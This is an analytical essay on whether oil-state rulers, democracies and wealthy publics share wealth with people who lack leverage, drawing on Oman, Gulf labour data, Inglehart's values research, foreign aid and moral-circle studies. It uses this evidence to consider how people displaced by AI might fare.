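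A ruler could also use force, but soldiers may defect (at least until machines replace them) and the fighting may spread. A poor government often has to choose between soldiers and schools, while one with oil can pay for both without taxing its rich supporters. Separatists are harder to buy off because they want to govern themselves, and better hospitals across the country do not give them that, so governments usually send the army.

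### How Oman changed course

Companies found oil in Oman in the mid-1960s, but Sultan Said refused to share much of the income. He was obsessed with staying out of debt and thought schooling encouraged rebellion. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." In 1968 he budgeted 75 percent of spending for defense, 1.3 percent for health and 0.8 percent for education.

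By then he was fighting a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar, where people resented staying poor while neighboring countries grew rich. In 1968 the rebels became openly Marxist and set out to liberate the whole country. The next year, a second group began organizing discontented young people elsewhere in Oman. When that group attacked the armed forces in 1970, Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British help.

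Within days, the new sultan made schools, clinics and water supplies a priority. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 to 68 by 1973. Qaboos also built up the army, and in 1975 defense and security still took 45 percent of a much larger budget. The new services drew some Dhofaris back to the government's side, and the army had defeated the remaining rebels by 1976. But British advisers had wanted this kind of development for years, and few oil states have had foreigners with so much influence over the ruler.

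### Evidence from other countries

Every Arabian oil monarchy eventually faced similar movements, so the region has no unthreatened country to compare with Oman. Eibl and Hertog therefore used data from around the world since 1950. They counted a country as oil-rich if it consistently had at least $500 of oil rents per person. They used expert ratings to identify when a mass movement became a substantial threat to the government.

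Their main method, generalized synthetic control, builds a stand-in for each threatened country, much as Masi and Ricciuti did for oil countries. It finds trends shared by countries that faced no such threat, measures how closely the threatened country followed each trend before the threat, and uses this to project how the country would have developed without it. If projected secondary school enrollment is 40 percent and actual enrollment is 55 percent, the estimated effect of the threat is 15 percentage points.

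They found the same figure, 15 points, for oil-rich countries in the 15 years after a movement first threatened the central government. Access to health care and education became more equal as well. The results for primary schooling were mixed, perhaps because many countries already enrolled nearly every child.

As a check, they used a difference-in-differences test, which compares changes in threatened countries with changes elsewhere over the same years. It let the effect vary with oil income:

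effect of a threat = α + δ × log(oil income per person).

A positive δ means that a threat improves welfare more where there is more oil. Eibl and Hertog found a positive δ for secondary enrollment and for equal access to health care and education.

Separatist threats had no consistent effect on welfare in oil-rich countries, and neither did threats to the central government in countries with little oil. So neither oil wealth nor a threat to the central government seems to have been enough on its own to make rulers provide for their people.

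The benefits followed left-wing movements but not religious or fascist ones, although there were too few of those to draw a firm conclusion. Left-wing rebels usually want a share of the wealth, which a ruler can give them. If people displaced by AI wanted power or respect more than money, a ruler would have less reason to offer them welfare.

Rebellions also do not happen at random, and bad public services may help cause them. Eibl and Hertog reply that this should make any improvement harder to detect, and that threatened countries had closely followed their projected trends before the threats arose. They did not test whether unthreatened oil states provide less than states without oil, so their study explains why some rulers are generous better than it shows that others are not. It also found that repression rose after every type of threat. Oil-rich rulers therefore seem to have bought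 more of both welfare and force, as the earlier model of a ruler's budget predicts.

### Was Qaboos simply kinder?

Qaboos may have cared about his people as well as feared them. Before he took power, he complained in private that his father was cut off from ordinary Omanis and ignored their demands. In 1971, British diplomats recorded that he fully understood how much Oman's stability depended on rapid development.

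His conduct after the danger passed is more informative. Leftist movements had virtually disappeared from Oman by the late 1970s, but the government kept providing generous services. A ruler who acted only from fear might have stopped, though even a cynical sultan would probably have kept the schools open, because closing them would have given people an obvious reason to unite against him.

The contrast between Qaboos and his father suggests that a ruler's character, or at least his judgment, matters. They governed the same country and faced the same rebels, but only Qaboos built schools on any scale. However, the rebellion also prompted him to remove his father. Similarly, in Abu Dhabi in 1966, Sheikh Zayed, with British support, overthrew a brother known for his reluctance to spend the oil money. If threats tend to get misers replaced, generosity will follow threats even when the new ruler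 is sincerely kind. Qaboos may have been benevolent, but Omanis had to wait for a revolt to benefit from it.

### Gulf citizens and the people who work for them

Pay in the Gulf oil states suggests that ordinary citizens share in the oil wealth, unlike in Equatorial Guinea, where most people are poor and only the ruling family lives well. The average Saudi worker earned 11,103 riyals a month, or about $3,000, at the end of 2025, according to official figures reported by the Saudi newspaper Okaz. The Times Kuwait reported an average of 1,571 dinars, about $5,100, for Kuwaitis in summer 2025. Governments share the money mainly through public employment. In 2022, 83.5 percent of working Gulf citizens had public-sector jobs, according to Arab Times, and the IMF (2026) noted that the Kuwaiti state employs nearly all Kuwaitis.

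Incomes vary a good deal around these averages. Citizens in Bahrain's private sector earn an average of 892 dinars a month, but News of Bahrain (2026) put median pay at only about 500 dinars, or $1,300. Some Gulf nationals also fell into poverty after the 2008 financial crisis, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *As the Gulf Region Seeks a Pivot*.

The generosity is mostly limited to citizens. GLMM's *Total population and percentage of nationals and non-nationals in GCC countries* shows how many residents it leaves out. The same newspapers, along with Arab Times (2025) for foreigners in Kuwait, report the difference in pay.

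| Country | Foreigners' share of residents, 2024 | Citizens' average monthly pay | Foreigners' average monthly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 44% | $3,000 | $1,100 |
| Kuwait | 68% | $5,100 | $1,100 |
| Bahrain | 53% | $2,400 (private), $2,600 (public) | $700 |

Education explains some of the pay gap between Saudi and foreign workers, since about 39 percent of working Saudis have a bachelor's degree. But in 2012, Saudi men earned on average two to seven times as much as foreign men in the same occupational category.

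The law also treats foreigners differently. Under the sponsorship system that Beblawi described, known as kafala, migrants need a sponsor, usually their employer, to live and work in the country. Sponsors have traditionally been able to stop workers from changing jobs or leaving the country, often by keeping the workers' passports. The Migration Policy Institute describes reforms prompted partly by foreign scrutiny before events such as the 2022 World Cup. Qatar changed its rules on leaving and changing jobs, and in 2021 Saudi Arabia gave many migrants the right to leave and return freely. Domestic workers and others on low wages have gained much less. In April 2026, UN experts urged Saudi Arabia to abolish the system in practice, citing wage theft and employers who still kept workers' identity documents (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

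Rulers do not always look after the people they need, as the treatment of migrant workers shows. Foreigners make up 78 percent of Saudi Arabia's workers, so the economy could hardly run without them. But an employer can replace one migrant with another, and the government can deport anyone who organizes a strike. Even essential workers have leverage only if they can withhold their work, which usually means acting together.

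Migrants still gain something from Gulf wealth. The Star's *For foreign workers in the Mideast, risk from the Iran war collides* (2026) reported that wages there are far higher than at home, and that many workers had to weigh them against the danger after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. Bahrain excluded migrants from its emergency wage support during that war, although they make up three-quarters of the private workforce and had paid into the emergency fund for years (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

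### Pensioners and disabled people

Democracies support many pensioners and disabled people who do no paid work and pay little income tax. This is a frequent counterexample to the fear that governments will abandon people once machines can do their jobs.

Pensioners' votes explain much of this support, but they explain less of the support for people with severe intellectual disabilities, some of whom cannot vote. Their relatives can vote, and would otherwise have to provide more of the care themselves. Other voters back such support partly as insurance for themselves, because they know they will probably grow old and might become disabled.

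Past contributions probably make pensions harder to cut, because people feel they have earned them. But people disabled from birth may receive support without ever having contributed, and Bahrain's migrants were left with nothing in the emergency even though they had contributed. Contributions seem to help mainly when the contributors, or people who sympathize with them, can punish a government that breaks its promise.

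Rulers also created these programs partly out of fear. Otto von Bismarck's government introduced old-age and disability insurance in Germany in 1889, partly to draw workers away from the socialists. Eibl and Hertog cite research finding that threats from the left led European elites to expand welfare before the Second World War and again during the Cold War. The programs have long outlasted the threats, as Oman's did.

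Norms best explain why democracies care for disabled people who have no vote, savings or family. Few voters gain anything from this care, but many would be ashamed to live in a country that refused it. Their benevolence is real, but they can also vote for the care. A ruler who faced no elections might share the norm, but nobody could make him follow it.

Pensioners are good evidence that people can live decently without being economically useful, provided they or their allies have political power. If AI took most jobs, the workers who now pay for pensions would need support themselves. They would have strong reason to vote for generous benefits, as long as their votes still decided who governed.

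### When money runs short

A government's budget cuts show whom it is most reluctant to upset. Bahrain ran a deficit of about $2.65 billion in 2024, according to The Media Line, and had been raising electricity and water prices for non-citizens since 2016. *HRH the Crown Prince and Prime Minister chairs the weekly Cabinet Meeting* (Bahrain Prime Minister's Office, 2025) describes the cabinet's next round of measures. Ministers kept the two lowest price bands unchanged for citizens' main homes but changed the prices for other users. They also exempted those homes from a new sewage fee and announced revised charges for foreign workers' permits and health care.

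Bahrain's parliament had insisted on protecting citizens' household bills, ORF Middle East reported, and the government gave way. Even a parliament with limited powers won citizens a protection that migrants had no way to demand. Citizens still pay a 10 percent sales tax. Bahrain has also permanently tied fuel prices to the world market, after presenting its 2016 and 2018 increases as temporary, according to the Gulf International Forum.

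Oman plans to introduce the Gulf's first personal income tax in January 2028. Deloitte's *Announcement of Personal Income Tax in Oman from 1 January 2028* (2025) gives the rate as 5 percent on income above 42,000 rials, about $109,000 a year. Muscat Daily reported that about 99 percent of citizens would not be affected and that the money would partly fund social protection. The exemption spares most Omanis the expense, but it also means they can't put pressure on the government by withholding income tax.

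The 2026 war hit Qatar harder, damaging its main gas facilities and disrupting exports. Government revenue in the first quarter was 23.5 percent lower than a year before. *Gulf States Tighten Their Belts* (Abdallah, 2026) reported that by August, Qatar had cut some departments' budgets by as much as 30 percent and foreign aid by about 85 percent. Qatar may have cut aid so deeply because foreign recipients cannot threaten the emir, but a sincerely kind ruler might also put his own people first.

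Qataris seem to care most about benefits that everyone can use. Gengler, Shockley and Ewers (2019), in *Refinancing the Rentier State*, asked them to choose between competing subsidies and kinds of state spending. The answers suggested that shared public goods do more to sustain citizens' support than private favors, which go disproportionately to the elite. A ruler who wanted to avoid unrest would therefore do better to cut the elite's privileges before public services such as hospitals, provided the elite could not overthrow him.

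Saudi Arabia has so far avoided that choice. *Saudi Arabia sees deeper budget deficits ahead* (Martin, 2026) reports that higher oil prices have largely made up for lower exports, but that spending is set to rise faster than revenue. Gulf governments can cover such gaps for a while by borrowing or drawing on savings. But Chatham House's *The Iran war is squeezing the Gulf’s plans for life after oil* (2026) warns that the war is straining the reserves meant to pay for the move away from oil. If those reserves run out, rulers will have to give their citizens less or tax many more of them.

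## Does growing up rich change what people value?

Most of the explanations so far take people's wants as given and describe how money or fear affects what they do. Ronald Inglehart, whose account of modernization Ross borrowed for his work on oil, thought that prosperity changes the wants themselves. He argued that people who grow up secure care less about money and order, and more about freedom and having a say. If he was right, AI-driven wealth might eventually make the public more tolerant and less willing to obey.

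### Scarcity and youth

Inglehart (2008), in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, based the theory on two hypotheses. The scarcity hypothesis is that people prioritize the pressing needs they can't take for granted, so hungry people put food before free speech. The socialization hypothesis is that people's basic values largely settle by adulthood and reflect the conditions they grew up in. A woman who went hungry as a child may still worry about prices long after she can afford everything she needs. A society's values therefore change mainly as younger generations replace older ones. Inglehart expected the first voters raised in an era of prosperity to appear 15 or 20 years after it began.

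He called the older priorities materialist and the newer ones post-materialist. The shortest version of his survey question asks people which two of four goals matter most for their country:

- maintaining order
- giving people more say in important government decisions
- fighting rising prices
- protecting freedom of speech

Someone who picks order and prices counts as a materialist and scores 1. Someone who picks free speech and more say counts as a post-materialist and scores 3. Anyone who picks one from each pair scores 2. A country with 10 percent materialists and 30 percent post-materialists would average 2.2. None of the four goals involves giving to others, so a post-materialist in this sense need not be generous.

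In 1970, surveys in six Western European countries found that materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over, while post-materialists were slightly ahead among people under about 25. Inglehart followed each generation through surveys until 2006 to test early critics' view that the young would become more materialist as they aged. Most generations ended up slightly more post-materialist than they had started, although recessions and inflation temporarily made every generation more materialist.

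Post-materialists became more common as the oldest generations died. In the early 1970s, materialists outnumbered post-materialists 4 to 1 in Western Europe and 3 to 1 in the United States. By 2006, post-materialists were slightly ahead in Western Europe and led 2 to 1 in the United States. Richer countries generally had more post-materialists. Materialists led 55 to 1 in Pakistan and 28 to 1 in Russia, while post-materialists led 5 to 1 in Sweden. These ratios leave out everyone with mixed priorities, so Sweden's could mean that 30 percent of people were post-materialists and 6 percent were materialists.

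The answers may reveal little about any one person. *Postmaterialism in world societies* (1999) cites earlier research in which Americans' answers to the four-item question looked basically random. If people chose two of the four goals at random, one-sixth would be classed as materialist, one-sixth as post-materialist and two-thirds as mixed. Random choices could not explain Pakistan's ratio, or gaps between generations that lasted for decades, so the question seems more useful for comparing large groups than individuals.

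A more serious objection is that education, rather than growing up rich, may be what changes values. Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, found that economic security in youth had no significant effect on people's later answers, while the state of the economy at the time of the interview did. Education explained why younger people were more post-materialist. Inglehart's later data do not settle this, because people keep their education as they age, so the differences between generations would persist under either explanation. If education is the cause, wealth that arrives without better schooling might not change values much.

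### From security to demands for democracy

Inglehart later treated post-materialism as part of a broader set of self-expression values, which also includes trust, tolerance, political activism and support for gender equality. These values spread quickly in Western Europe. In five countries there, the share of people who thought homosexuality was never justifiable fell from 44 percent in 1981 to 21 percent in 2006. The share who thought men had more right than women to scarce jobs fell from 34 percent in 1990 to 20 percent in 2006.

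Tolerance and sharing don't necessarily go together, though. In Inglehart's comparison of countries, populations with stronger self-expression values were less likely to say the government should ensure everyone is provided for, perhaps partly because many of them already had welfare states. But he also expected politics to shift from redistributing income toward improving quality of life. That shift would be unwelcome to people who had lost their wages to AI.

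In *The Role of Ordinary People in Democratization* (2008), Inglehart and Christian Welzel argued that development gives ordinary people both these values and more resources, which together let them put effective pressure on elites. Secure people are less willing to defer to strong leaders, so they see autocracy as illegitimate and organize against it. AI could make people comfortable enough to want more say while taking away the jobs and skills that helped them get it.

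In *Democracy by demand*, Dahlum and Knutsen doubt that self-expression values produce democracy. They reproduced the strong link that Inglehart and Welzel had found across countries. But when they controlled for more national differences and estimated missing data so that they could compare 92 countries instead of 52, the link was no longer statistically significant. Values and democracy also changed separately in several countries. Taiwan, South Africa and Slovakia became much more democratic in the 1990s without a shift in values, while Russia and Jordan moved toward self-expression values without democratizing.

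They think the influence mostly runs the other way, with people learning tolerance and trust by living in a democracy. In 1959–60, about a decade after the Allies imposed democracy on West Germany, 19 percent of its people thought most people could be trusted. By 2013, 45 percent of Germans did. Germany also became much richer over those years, so the example also fits Inglehart's theory.

For their wider results, Dahlum and Knutsen had to estimate values for most years, because the values surveys ran in only five waves between 1981 and 2009 and many countries missed some. Their method accurately reproduced the survey results they already had, but a few decades may still be too short to detect an effect that takes generations.

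Even a public that strongly wants democracy may not get it, because a government can buy off some opponents and stop others from organizing. Iranians score fairly high on self-expression values, but their government has cut internet and phone access during unrest.

Critics also question the measurements. Welzel refined self-expression values into an index of emancipative values, which measures support for personal freedom and equal opportunities. Sokolov, in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, found that scores are not comparable across countries and cultural regions. One problem is that different attitudes can produce the same score. A person who wants free speech but rejects homosexuality might score the same as someone with the opposite views, although only the first would be likely to march against censorship. Defenders reply that a country's average can predict important things about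 it even if the items don't fit together neatly for each person. That may justify using the index for forecasts, but it doesn't show which of the attitudes, if any, causes democracy.

An older dispute is over whether rising income itself makes countries more democratic. The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but modernization theory also predicts that Colombia will become more democratic as it gets richer. In *Income and Democracy*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) tested this by comparing countries with their own pasts. They found no such effect after 1960, or over the whole twentieth century in the smaller group of countries with long enough records. Income and democracy did rise together over 500 years, but they suspect this is because some countries took a path toward both at turning points such as colonization, not because one caused the other.

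Other economists dispute this. *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that the original paper's method was bound to find no effect, and that a small change to it reveals a strong effect. *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures* finds that income does affect democracy, but differently in former colonies than in other countries, depending partly on their early institutions. Growth may therefore help democracy in some places, but these findings give no reason to expect it to do so everywhere or within a few years.

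### Why rich countries turned to authoritarian parties

Authoritarian parties have succeeded in some of the world's richest countries, which seems to conflict with the idea that security makes people tolerant and suspicious of strong leaders. In their 2019 book *Cultural Backlash*, Pippa Norris and Inglehart argued that the change in values had itself provoked a reaction among older, less educated and more religious people, who felt like strangers in their own countries, and that economic insecurity made this reaction worse. In their view, these voters helped elect leaders whom the book classes as authoritarian populists, including Donald Trump.

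On this account, the backlash should fade as older generations die, but in Germany's 2025 election the far-right AfD did about as well among voters under 25 as among voters overall. Insecurity explains this better than a backlash by older people. Inglehart had already noticed that Western Europeans born after 1965 were no more post-materialist than the generation before them, and he blamed rising inequality, welfare cuts and youth unemployment. Average income kept growing, but most people gained little. If AI made a few owners very rich and everyone else anxious about the next payment, the economy would be rich, but most people would lack the security that the theory requires.

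### Getting rich from oil

Oil states are a good test because they grew rich without most of the changes in work that accompanied wealth elsewhere. *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self-Expression Values* (Inglehart, 2007) predicted that Kuwait would be more post-materialist than poor countries such as Yemen, but not especially so. Inglehart reasoned that these values depend on feeling secure, and that unequal incomes and ineffective government had kept many people in the Gulf from growing up with that feeling.

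That explanation seems weak for Kuwaiti citizens, since most of those who work have government jobs. The blog post *Has prosperity fuelled secular liberalism* reports that 73 percent of Kuwaitis call their economy good and 65 percent say they live better than their parents did. Yet 47 percent prefer men and women to be physically separate at work, and 56 percent say a woman may not travel abroad alone. Kuwaitis are also more likely than Egyptians, who are much poorer, to name religious figures as role models. These figures show that a population can be comfortable and optimistic without holding the values that Inglehart associated with security, though they don't show whether Kuwaitis have become more liberal over time.

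Governments can also affect how secure people feel. The Carnegie Endowment (2016), a think tank, found that Gulf citizens who worried more about security would accept a weaker economy in return for stability. It argued that governments could exploit those worries. A ruler who wanted a rich population to stay obedient might therefore have reason to make it feel less safe.

Ross's explanation, in *Oil, Islam, and Women* (2008), is that oil wealth reduces the number of women in paid work. Oil exports raise the value of a country's currency, which makes imports cheap and hurts local factories. In many developing countries, women work mainly in such factories and on farms, while the construction and retail jobs that oil money creates go to men. Men's higher pay and government benefits also reduce a family's need for a second income. With fewer women in jobs, fewer meet other women at work, organize,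 or become important enough to the economy that politicians must respect them.

South Korea took the opposite route. In 1930, 90 percent of Korean women were illiterate. By 1975, industries that employed mostly women produced 70 percent of the country's exports. Women in those industries organized for better conditions and equal rights, and later won reforms to employment and family law.

Across 161 countries, Ross found that an extra $1,280 of oil rent per person was associated with a share of parliamentary seats held by women about 2 percentage points lower, after allowing for the benefits of higher income. The gap was much clearer in the Middle East, where women held 3 percent of seats in oil-rich countries and 9 percent in others. In developing countries elsewhere, women held about 14 percent of seats whether or not the country was rich in oil. Ross also noted that the oil boom of the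 1970s did not reduce women's employment in countries such as Norway, Mexico and Malaysia, where women could work in most industries.

In *Mecca or oil*, Norris (2011) objected that Ross had rejected cultural explanations without examining people's attitudes. Using surveys from at least 75 societies, she found that living in a mainly Muslim society was the strongest predictor of traditional views on gender equality. Once she accounted for religion, income, education and other factors, oil wealth was associated with more liberal views. But people in paid work were also more liberal, as Ross's argument would suggest. Writing as a woman from Qatar in *Critique of Michael L. Ross' Article, "Oil, Islam, and Women"*, Tofol Al-Nasr (2009) argued that Islam, as a basis for what she called "Bedouin biases", was the main cause of women's unequal citizenship.

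Two other critics, Groh and Rothschild, argued in *Oil, Islam, Women, and Geography* that the link between oil and women's work came entirely from differences between regions. Ross answered in *What's So Special about the Arabian Peninsula* that they had not identified anything except oil that sets the peninsula apart from the rest of the Middle East. Comparing countries may never settle this, because the countries with the most oil per person are neighbors that share much of their history.

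Changes over time give Ross some support. Mohtadi (2024) found that falling oil prices led more women in oil states to take jobs, and described how Saudi Arabia changed its policies after prices collapsed in 2014. The government had kept its rules through decades of wealth, and may have relaxed them because it needed women to work.

Neither side's evidence suggests that money alone makes a society liberal. Norris found richer countries more liberal on average, but religious tradition mattered more for views on gender equality. If Ross is right that jobs help people organize and change their views, AI wealth would share oil's drawback of bringing in money without employing many people. It would arrive in societies where most women already have jobs, and those women might keep their values for life, but their grandchildren could grow up without the same experience of work.

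### High incomes or rising ones?

The economist Benjamin Friedman argued in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that tolerance depends more on whether incomes are rising than on how high they are. People judge how well they are doing by comparing themselves with their own past and with other people. When most of them are living better than they used to, they worry less about their neighbors getting ahead and are more willing to accept immigrants and extend opportunities to minorities. When incomes stall, people can become less tolerant and generous, even in a rich country. Friedman acknowledged the Great Depression as an exception, because Americans responded to it with the New Deal.

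If AI owners paid every adult a comfortable income that never rose, Inglehart would expect children who grew up on it to be tolerant, as long as they felt sure it would continue. Friedman would expect resentment within a few years, especially if the owners' wealth kept growing. The stalled value change among younger Western Europeans fits Friedman's view at least as well as Inglehart's, because most people's incomes there had nearly stopped rising. Kuwait fits neither view well, because most Kuwaitis say they live better than their parents.

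In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of U.S. Political Differences* (2023), Sahil Chinoy, Nathan Nunn, Sandra Sequeira and Stefanie Stantcheva studied a possible reason why growth affects tolerance. They surveyed about 20,000 Americans on whether life is zero-sum, meaning that one group's gains usually come at another's expense. People whose families had moved up economically were less likely to think so, as were those who had grown up in periods of faster growth. People who saw life as zero-sum were more likely to want less immigration, but also to support redistribution and affirmative action.

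Growing up during economic growth might therefore make people more welcoming to newcomers and less inclined to tax the rich. Similarly, people who hold what Inglehart calls self-expression values tend to be more tolerant, but not more likely to want the government to provide for everyone. A founder who made her fortune during a boom may sincerely believe that it left nobody worse off, so she could be free of prejudice and still see no reason she should have to share it.

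### Whose values change, and when

These surveys mostly describe ordinary citizens, who would have little control over AI wealth unless their votes or protests still counted. Inglehart and Welzel argued that elites' values tend to resemble those of the society they come from, which gives some hope for countries where leaders come from a broad public. Dahlum and Knutsen cite research on political elites in East and West Germany, who had shared a culture before the war. West German elites became more attached to democratic values after years of democracy, while East German elites did not. This suggests that the institutions rulers work in can shape their values, which supports the institutions view more than the abundance view.

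The people who control AI wealth are also mostly adults already, so getting richer can't change their upbringing. Many founders and executives of American AI companies grew up in comfortable homes in rich countries, so by Inglehart's theory, their values already reflect whatever effect early security has.

The public would change slowly too. If AI made everyone secure in 2030, children under ten at the time would not make up most of the adult population until about 2070. Until then, most voters would have grown up before the change. So would nearly everyone who decided how to divide the new wealth in its first decades.

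## Does moral concern widen as societies grow richer?

Post-materialist values concern what people want for their own country, not whether they care about foreigners or animals. A person's or society's moral circle is the set of beings whose interests they think matter. If that circle tends to grow with wealth, people who lost their leverage to AI might still do well, because the powerful would care about them anyway.

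*Moral circle expansion* (Anthis and Paez, 2021) traces the modern use of the image of an expanding moral circle to the historian W. E. H. Lecky. In 1869, he thought that concern had spread from the family to the nation and would eventually include all of humanity, and finally animals. The philosopher Peter Singer offered an explanation in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), starting from evolution, which favors care for relatives and for people likely to help in return. But people also live in groups and have to justify what they do. A hunter who wants more of the meat can't justify it just by saying that he is the one asking, because everyone else could say the same. He has to give a reason that would count equally for anyone else it applied to, such as having tracked the animal.

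Once people argue like this, somebody eventually asks why their group should count for more than outsiders. "Because it's ours" is no better a reason than "because it's me". Singer therefore thought reasoning could lead people to conclusions they had not intended to reach.

Money plays no direct part in this account, but it could help widen moral concern by paying for education and by leaving people with less to fear from outsiders. People's survey answers could still differ from their conduct, because acting on the belief that a stranger matters may require them to give up a great deal, while agreeing with it in a survey does not.

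### Measuring the circle

In *Moral expansiveness*, Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016) turned the idea into a questionnaire. Respondents place 30 entities, from relatives and fellow citizens to villains, animals and plants, in a set of rings. Each entity scores 3 in the inner ring, 2 in the next, 1 on the fringes and 0 outside, so totals range from 0 to 90. *Moral expansiveness* reports that people with higher scores volunteered more and were more willing to sacrifice their lives for others.

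*Moral Expansiveness Around the World* (Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues, 2022) reports scores on the questionnaire from 6,665 university students in 36 countries. Students in richer, more prosperous or more democratic countries did not score detectably higher. Only about 4 percent of the variation was between countries, so a country's average typically differed from the overall average of 46 by less than 3 points, compared with about 13 points for an individual.

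Students are a poor sample for this purpose, since those in Uganda or Pakistan are probably much better off than most people there. The researchers also tested income and general prosperity together, which makes it harder to detect an effect of either. But with so little variation between countries, national wealth could not have explained much in this sample.

Trust mattered more. Within countries, students who trusted most other people had somewhat larger moral circles, and students who saw a wider gap between the richest and the poorest had slightly smaller ones. Official measures of inequality showed no link to the size of these circles. Kirkland and colleagues point out that caring about more beings might make people more trusting, rather than the reverse. If perceived inequality does narrow people's concern, highly visible AI fortunes might make a rich society a little less generous.

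The Global Preferences Survey, which Armin Falk and colleagues published in 2018, covered about 80,000 people in 76 countries, not only students. To measure altruism, the researchers asked people how willing they were to give to good causes without expecting anything back, and how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros (or a similar sum in local terms) they would donate. People in richer countries were much more patient on average, but not clearly more altruistic.

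### What rich countries give away

Anthis and Paez distinguish the moral circle people report from the one their choices imply. Foreign aid is a rough measure of the circle implied by choices, because its recipients can't vote in the countries that pay for it.

In the early 1960s, the main donor governments gave about half a percent of their national income in foreign aid. Income per person in those countries has since roughly tripled. The OECD (2026), an organization of mostly rich countries, put the share at 0.34 percent in 2024 and 0.26 percent in 2025. Total aid has still grown since the 1960s, because the donors' economies grew by more than the share fell. But if donors had kept giving the same share, as in the more cautious version of the abundance argument, they would be giving about twice as much as they do now.

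Recent changes in aid have not followed the economy either, as figures from the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) show.

| Year | Change in aid, after inflation | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +4.0% | −4.1% |
| 2021 | +8.1% | +6.3% |
| 2022 | +16.8% | +3.3% |
| 2023 | +1.0% | +1.8% |
| 2024 | −6.1% | +1.8% |
| 2025 | −23.1% | +1.7% |

Foreign aid rose in 2020, when the pandemic shrank economies, and had its largest fall on record in 2025, when economies were growing. The United States cut its aid by 57 percent, which accounted for three-quarters of the drop. DW reported that it now gives less, relative to its economy, than any of the other 33 main donors. Norway gave 1.03 percent of its income, and Denmark, Luxembourg and Sweden were the only others to meet the United Nations target of 0.7 percent.

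These figures probably overstate benevolence. They include $23 billion that donors spent on refugees inside their own borders. Ukraine received $44.9 billion, partly as loans, while all of sub-Saharan Africa received $29.2 billion. Europeans may sympathize with Ukrainians, but they also have a strong interest of their own in stopping Russia.

Many governments said they were cutting aid because they needed the money for defense. *Rising Military Spending in the Context of Falling Development Assistance* (Liang and Tian, 2026) found that the savings were small compared with the planned increases in military spending, so governments could have rearmed and kept most of their aid. Fear seems to have made the cuts easier to justify, which fits the view that rich people need to feel safe before they are generous.

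The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) forecast that aid would fall by another 6.9 percent in 2026, to its lowest level since 2014. The poorest recipients were expected to lose more, with direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa falling by 11.6 percent. Autocratic rulers, who answer to few people, can raise or cut aid quickly. The United Arab Emirates gave 56 percent more in 2025 and Qatar gave 23 percent more, but Qatar then made deep cuts in 2026.

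### Farmed animals

Concern for animals is a harder test than concern for foreigners, because animals can't vote, strike, pay taxes or revolt, and being kind to them means people have to give something up at every meal.

So far, wealth has mostly made things worse for farmed animals. In China, the yearly meat supply per person rose from under 5 kilograms in 1961 to about 60 in the early 2020s, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The figure for the United States is about twice that. India's is far lower, even for a country with its income, largely because of religious customs. Richer consumers also tend to buy more chicken, and it takes more than a hundred chickens to supply as much meat as one steer.

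Farmers met this demand mainly by confining large numbers of animals indoors. Anthis and Paez report that about 99 percent of American farmed animals live on factory farms. In a survey they cite, 87 percent of American adults agreed that farmed animals feel pain and discomfort about as much as humans do. Yet the share who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at 5 or 6 percent since 1999. Anthis and Paez conclude that the moral circle implied by people's choices has clearly shrunk, even though the one they report may be growing to include animals.

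Rich countries have also passed most of the laws that protect these animals. The European Union's ban on barren battery cages for hens took effect in 2012. In 2018, about 63 percent of California's voters backed a law that sets minimum space for hens, breeding pigs and calves raised for veal, and applies the same rules to products from other states. Most of those voters must have been buying meat or eggs from animals kept in worse conditions than the law allows.

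That is less hypocritical than it sounds, because one shopper who pays extra for better eggs hardly changes anything, while a law makes everybody pay at once, as in Forethought's model of shared goods. People's weak concern for animals may achieve more through votes than through shopping. But these laws mostly ban particular cages and do little to change the number of animals or the breeding that makes chickens grow painfully fast. In 2021 the European Commission promised to propose, by the end of 2023, a ban on the remaining cages, but it missed the deadline.

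People who expect abundance to make the future kinder can fairly answer that nobody wants farmed animals to suffer. If meat grown without animals became as cheap and tasty as chicken, most people would presumably switch. But technology also made cruelty profitable on a scale no medieval farmer could have managed, through cheap feed, antibiotics and automated sheds. People got used to the low prices long before they had a painless alternative.

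### Is the circle really expanding?

Gwern argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that moral concern seems to have widened partly because people overlook those who have lost it. The ancient Greeks spent heavily to respect their gods' wishes. Many societies fed and honored their dead ancestors, while modern courts often override a dead person's will. Gwern also counts fetuses, prisoners held for years in solitary confinement, and animals among those who have lost moral concern. Medieval courts sometimes put animals on trial and acquitted them.

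Some of these changes reflect different beliefs about facts rather than different values. Gwern cites C. S. Lewis's point that people who stop executing witches because they no longer believe in witches have not become more humane. By the same logic, people who stop sacrificing to Apollo because they no longer believe in him have not become more callous. The decline in concern for gods is therefore weak evidence that moral concern has narrowed. But a loss of belief cannot explain changes in the treatment of prisoners and chickens, since nobody doubts that they exist.

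In another example, which bears directly on wealth, Gwern notes that the United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades. He thinks this is because the country is so secure that no traitor could do it much harm. He expects this leniency would end if a real threat appeared. On this view, safety can make people behave better without changing whom they care about, and the better behavior lasts only as long as they are safe.

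Anthis and Paez accept that moral concern does not inevitably widen, and that concern for ancestors and the natural world has shrunk in some societies. They still think concern for one excluded group tends to help the next. For example, William Wilberforce, who led the parliamentary campaign against the slave trade, also helped found Britain's first animal protection society. Anthis and Paez think societies are unlikely to reverse the inclusion of women or racial minorities, but more likely to stop widening their concern before it covers every being that can suffer.

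In *Beyond the Expanding Circle* (2026), the philosopher Rafael Ruiz distinguishes the width of a moral circle, which is who counts at all, from its depth, which is how much weight they get. Singer would give similar interests equal weight whoever has them, which Ruiz pictures as a cylinder. Most people's concern is closer to a cone, with full weight for their families and much less for strangers and animals. Someone who lost her job to AI would almost certainly still be inside the moral circle of the people who owned the machines. Her standard of living would depend on how much weight they gave her interests when those conflicted with their own, and national aid budgets of 0.26 percent of national income suggest that this weight can be very small.

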